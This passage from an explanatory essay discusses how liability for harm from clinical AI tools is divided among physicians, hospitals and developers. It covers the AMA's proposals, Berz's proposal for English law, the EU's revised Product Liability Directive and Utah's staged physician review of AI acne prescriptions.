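*Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026), by a former independent medical examiner in Texas, argues that a doctor who is given a finished note and asked to sign it is liable as a reviewer but lacks the conditions for real review. A vendor's disclaimer can make this worse, because the doctor has agreed in writing that the judgement was hers alone.

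*Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?*, published by Healthcare in Europe, summarises a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article by researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin. The *JAMA* article argues that people increasingly expect physicians to use AI to reduce errors before suitable laws are in place, and that this could worsen both burnout and the errors themselves. A doctor can go wrong by trusting a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one, and the article describes the expectation that she will always know which is which as superhuman. It reports no experiment and does not measure how much burnout or error this expectation causes.

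### Blaming the hospital

Members of the public blame hospitals as well as doctors. Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues ran two experiments, published in 2026, on how people react to a hospital after a patient's care goes wrong. According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, participants were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider suing when AI was involved than when only a physician was. The reaction was weaker when the physician seemed to be working actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

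The study compares a hospital that uses AI with one that doesn't, so it can't show whether people blame the hospital more than the doctor. It does suggest that a hospital can't count on people directing all their anger at its doctors. The researchers recommend oversight that is both visible and meaningful, but a hospital worried about complaints could get much of the benefit from visibility alone, because a patient who hears that "your doctor reviewed the AI's findings" can't tell whether the review took ten minutes or two seconds.

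### The American Medical Association's policy

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, has been asking for a change in the law for some time. Its *White House AI Action Plan* supported efforts to limit physicians' liability for "AI errors and performance issues". An issue brief from late October 2026 set out separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. According to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA argued that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of its development and use is outside their control.

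In November the AMA called for federal and state laws. Bettelheim describes three main demands:

- Physicians should have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

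The AMA's example is a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. Few people would call the physician careless for missing the error.

The first demand depends largely on the phrase "as intended", which could protect either too many doctors or too few. Sotillo used the weight-loss program much as its designers meant her to, by following its recommendations, so a literal reading might have protected her even though she had not read the label on the drug. But a maker could in effect decide how much protection doctors had through what it wrote in its manual. If the manual said that a physician must independently confirm every result, any doctor who failed to do so would be using the product in an unintended way and would lose her protection, even if nobody could confirm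 the results in the time available.

The second demand has a sounder basis because a hospital that requires a tool has usually also chosen it, set it up and decided how many patients each doctor sees. An employer is already liable for an employee's negligence, so the AMA's rule would matter when the doctor had acted reasonably but the required tool had still caused harm. Hospitals could try to avoid the rule by recommending a tool instead of requiring it, while setting a workload that nobody could manage without it.

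Insurance matters because an injured patient gains little from winning a case against a start-up with no money. Mello advises healthcare providers to use their bargaining power, while it is a buyer's market, to ask developers for adequate insurance, a promise to cover the provider's losses (indemnification), and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use will not apply. Some contracts instead make the buyer cover the vendor's losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework targets these vendor indemnification clauses. A large hospital chain may be able to negotiate such a clause away, but a practice with three doctors probably can't, which is a good reason to address these clauses by law.

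Disclosure would help patients but might not reduce doctors' liability. If a maker discloses that its tool often misses a disease in people under 40, a doctor has the information she needs to review its output properly, but if she relies on it for a 29-year-old, she can no longer use her best excuse, that she didn't know about the problem.

Hospitals and device makers each favor rules that would limit their own burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to spot. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The FDA regulates only software that counts as a medical device, so its rules would not cover some of the tools that doctors use.

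### Would a shield stop doctors checking?

One objection to the AMA's first demand is that a doctor who can't be sued has less reason to look for mistakes. In June 2026 the AMA itself adopted policies describing physician oversight as essential whenever AI is used in patient care, so it seems odd to remove one of the main penalties for neglecting that oversight.

In the earlier heart-attack example, a $50 re-examination caught half of the score's errors and prevented an average of $2,500 of harm per patient. A doctor with complete immunity would owe no damages whether or not they did the re-examination.

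Supporters can reply that the incentive would shift to the developer. If the developer must pay for the harm, its claims would average $5,000 per patient without the re-examination and $2,500 with it. It could afford to pay the hospital to review every result, or refuse to supply hospitals that don't. This works only if the developer can tell real reviews from quick approvals. If it sees only a list of signatures, it may pay for reviews that weren't properly done.

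Their other reply is that the threat of a lawsuit does little good when a doctor can't find the errors. If the same re-examination catches only one error in 200, it prevents $25 of harm and costs $50. Liability then encourages doctors to do work that isn't worth the cost, or to order tests that protect them more than their patients. The licensing body could still discipline a doctor who approved results without reading them.

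Both replies suggest that protection should depend on whether the doctor had a realistic chance to catch the error. Mello's advice on assessing an AI tool's legal risk includes a similar factor she calls "catch opportunity", which covers how urgent the decision is and whether a clinician, the patient or another system could notice a mistake. Protection on these terms would cover a doctor who could not have known that a laboratory result was missing, but not one who failed to read a drug label.

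A shield this narrow would not change the standard of care much, because a doctor who took reasonable care is not negligent anyway. Its main benefit would be to let a judge end the case early, before it reached a jury that might hold the AI's correct answer against the doctor, as the mock jurors did in the brain-bleed experiment.

### Berz's proposal for English law

Berz would keep doctors legally accountable but require institutions to do much more before doctors have any duty to follow a machine. Some American scholars have predicted that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use AI where it is demonstrably better than they are. Berz argues that better average results are not enough to create that duty.

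One of her reasons is that a court judges a particular doctor, not the average one. She cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of doctors. The other 15% did at least as well, so a patient who says the doctor should have deferred to the AI would have to show that it was better than that doctor for that kind of patient. Groups that combined people and AI did best, because people and AI made different mistakes. A doctor who always deferred would lose that advantage.

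She is also concerned about patients whom the training data represent poorly. An invented example shows how a good average can hide the problem.

| | Common cases (900 patients) | Unusual cases (100 patients) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 810 correct | 85 correct | 895 |
| AI alone | 855 correct | 60 correct | 915 |
| Doctor follows the AI only in common cases | 855 correct | 85 correct | 940 |

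The AI is better overall, but requiring doctors to always follow it would cause 25 more wrong diagnoses among the unusual patients. The best policy is to follow it selectively. A doctor can do that only if somebody has measured the AI's results for each group, which she can hardly do using only her own patients.

Berz therefore assigns that work to institutions. Any duty to use a tool or follow its output would arise only if her two transparency requirements were met and the tool had both regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as NICE or one of the medical royal colleges.

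Once a tool meets the conditions for use, the burden would shift to the doctor, who would normally have to use it or explain why she did not. Acceptable reasons would include the tool being unavailable, the patient being outside the group it was designed for, or the patient refusing after being properly informed. General unease would not be enough. This requirement gives the doctor a reason to consider whether the tool suits her patient, while a signature alone does not show that she has done so. It also makes her depend heavily on the quality of the endorsement, and a body that approves a tool once may not notice if its performance later gets worse.

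The last part of the proposal concerns evidence. Patients sometimes argue that an accident speaks for itself, meaning that it would not normally have happened without carelessness. Berz thinks this will rarely work for AI, because even a well-tested system makes mistakes, and because developers, hospitals and clinicians usually share control of it. She relies instead on a principle about missing evidence from *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). In that case, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the court told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

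A court could treat missing AI records the same way. Suppose a hospital deletes its risk scores after a month, and a patient who later has a heart attack claims that her score was high. If the hospital had a duty to keep the scores, partly to protect patients like her, the court may infer that it was. Berz writes that whoever uses a black box may not be permitted to use its opacity to avoid liability.

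The inference should count against whoever controlled the records. That will often be the hospital or the developer, so this part of the proposal moves responsibility away from the person who signs. But the inference only helps when someone failed to keep or disclose records. If the hospital hands over a complete log and no expert can explain the score, the patient is no better off. Short retention periods are another weakness. Berz notes that the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems, while an injured patient in England generally has three years to sue.

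Berz accepts that negligence law will not resolve every case, and mentions no-fault compensation schemes as one alternative, which would probably need legislation. The legal scholar Phillip Morgan proposes a statute that would make organisations vicariously liable for AI, roughly as employers are for their staff.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone furthest in making developers liable, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal that dealt most directly with negligence, the AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. Berz points out that it was nevertheless based on the assumption that a clinician who acts on an AI's advice raises no special difficulty.

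The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to replace rules from 1985, which had left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

| Question | Rule in the new directive |
|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Yes, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, but not free and open-source software developed outside a business |
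| Can a maker be liable for defects that appear after sale? | Yes, if they come from updates, missing safety updates or other changes under its control |
| Can the maker withhold technical evidence? | A court can order disclosure if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses |
| What if the technology is too complex for the patient to prove her case? | A court can presume a defect, causation or both if she shows that they are likely |
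| Does a doctor's mistake reduce what the maker owes the patient? | No, although the maker may be able to recover a share from the doctor |
| Can a contract exclude the maker's liability to the patient? | No |

Several of these rules would have helped the American plaintiffs who could not explain why the software had failed. HeartWise could not have used its licence with the clinic to limit what it owed an injured patient, and a maker could not escape liability by arguing that the doctor should have caught the mistake. A hospital could also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified a tool without involving the original maker, for example by retraining a model on its own patients' data.

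However, a wrong answer does not necessarily make a product defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a maker has disclosed that its tool misses 10% of brain bleeds, one missed bleed is weak evidence of a defect. In most countries a maker can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The directive covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss, so it does not help a client whose lawyer filed invented cases.

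Under the directive, a patient can still sue the doctor for negligence under national law, but she can also sue another defendant, usually one with more money. That may reduce the pressure on doctors in practice without weakening their reason to check the AI's recommendations, so the objection about incentives applies less to the directive than to the AMA's shield.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date, so as of 5 December no court could have decided a claim under them. Some countries may well be late, as they often are with EU directives. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The old rules will continue to apply to tools already on the market, so the first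 judgments on medical AI under the new rules may be years away.

### Utah's stages

These proposals all concern who pays after an injury. A pilot program in Utah instead sets out in advance how much checking physicians must do. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had approved the program, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments.

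| Stage | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The final stage of Utah's plan drops the doctor's signature on each prescription and keeps a smaller amount of review, which a physician may have time to do properly. Other systems may keep the doctor's approval on each decision long after she has stopped looking closely, which misleads patients and courts about what she did.

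The early stages can also give a rough estimate of how often the AI is wrong. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits roughly double, so it would be worth planting a few wrong prescriptions to see whether the physicians object.

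A limit of 0.6% is reassuring for a cream that may irritate the skin but would be alarming for a drug like Cytomel, where a wrong prescription can kill. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be about a 61% chance that the first 500 included no dangerous ones, in which case the physicians would move on to weekly samples without having seen the problem. The same three stages would need to cover far more prescriptions for riskier drugs.

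The stages alone do not determine who is liable. A physician who checks 20 prescriptions in a week could hardly be negligent for missing an error in one outside her sample. If a patient whose prescription she did not check has a bad reaction, he would have to seek compensation from the company. He would then face the obstacles to suing a software developer under American law, unless the state had required the company to accept liability as a condition of the pilot.
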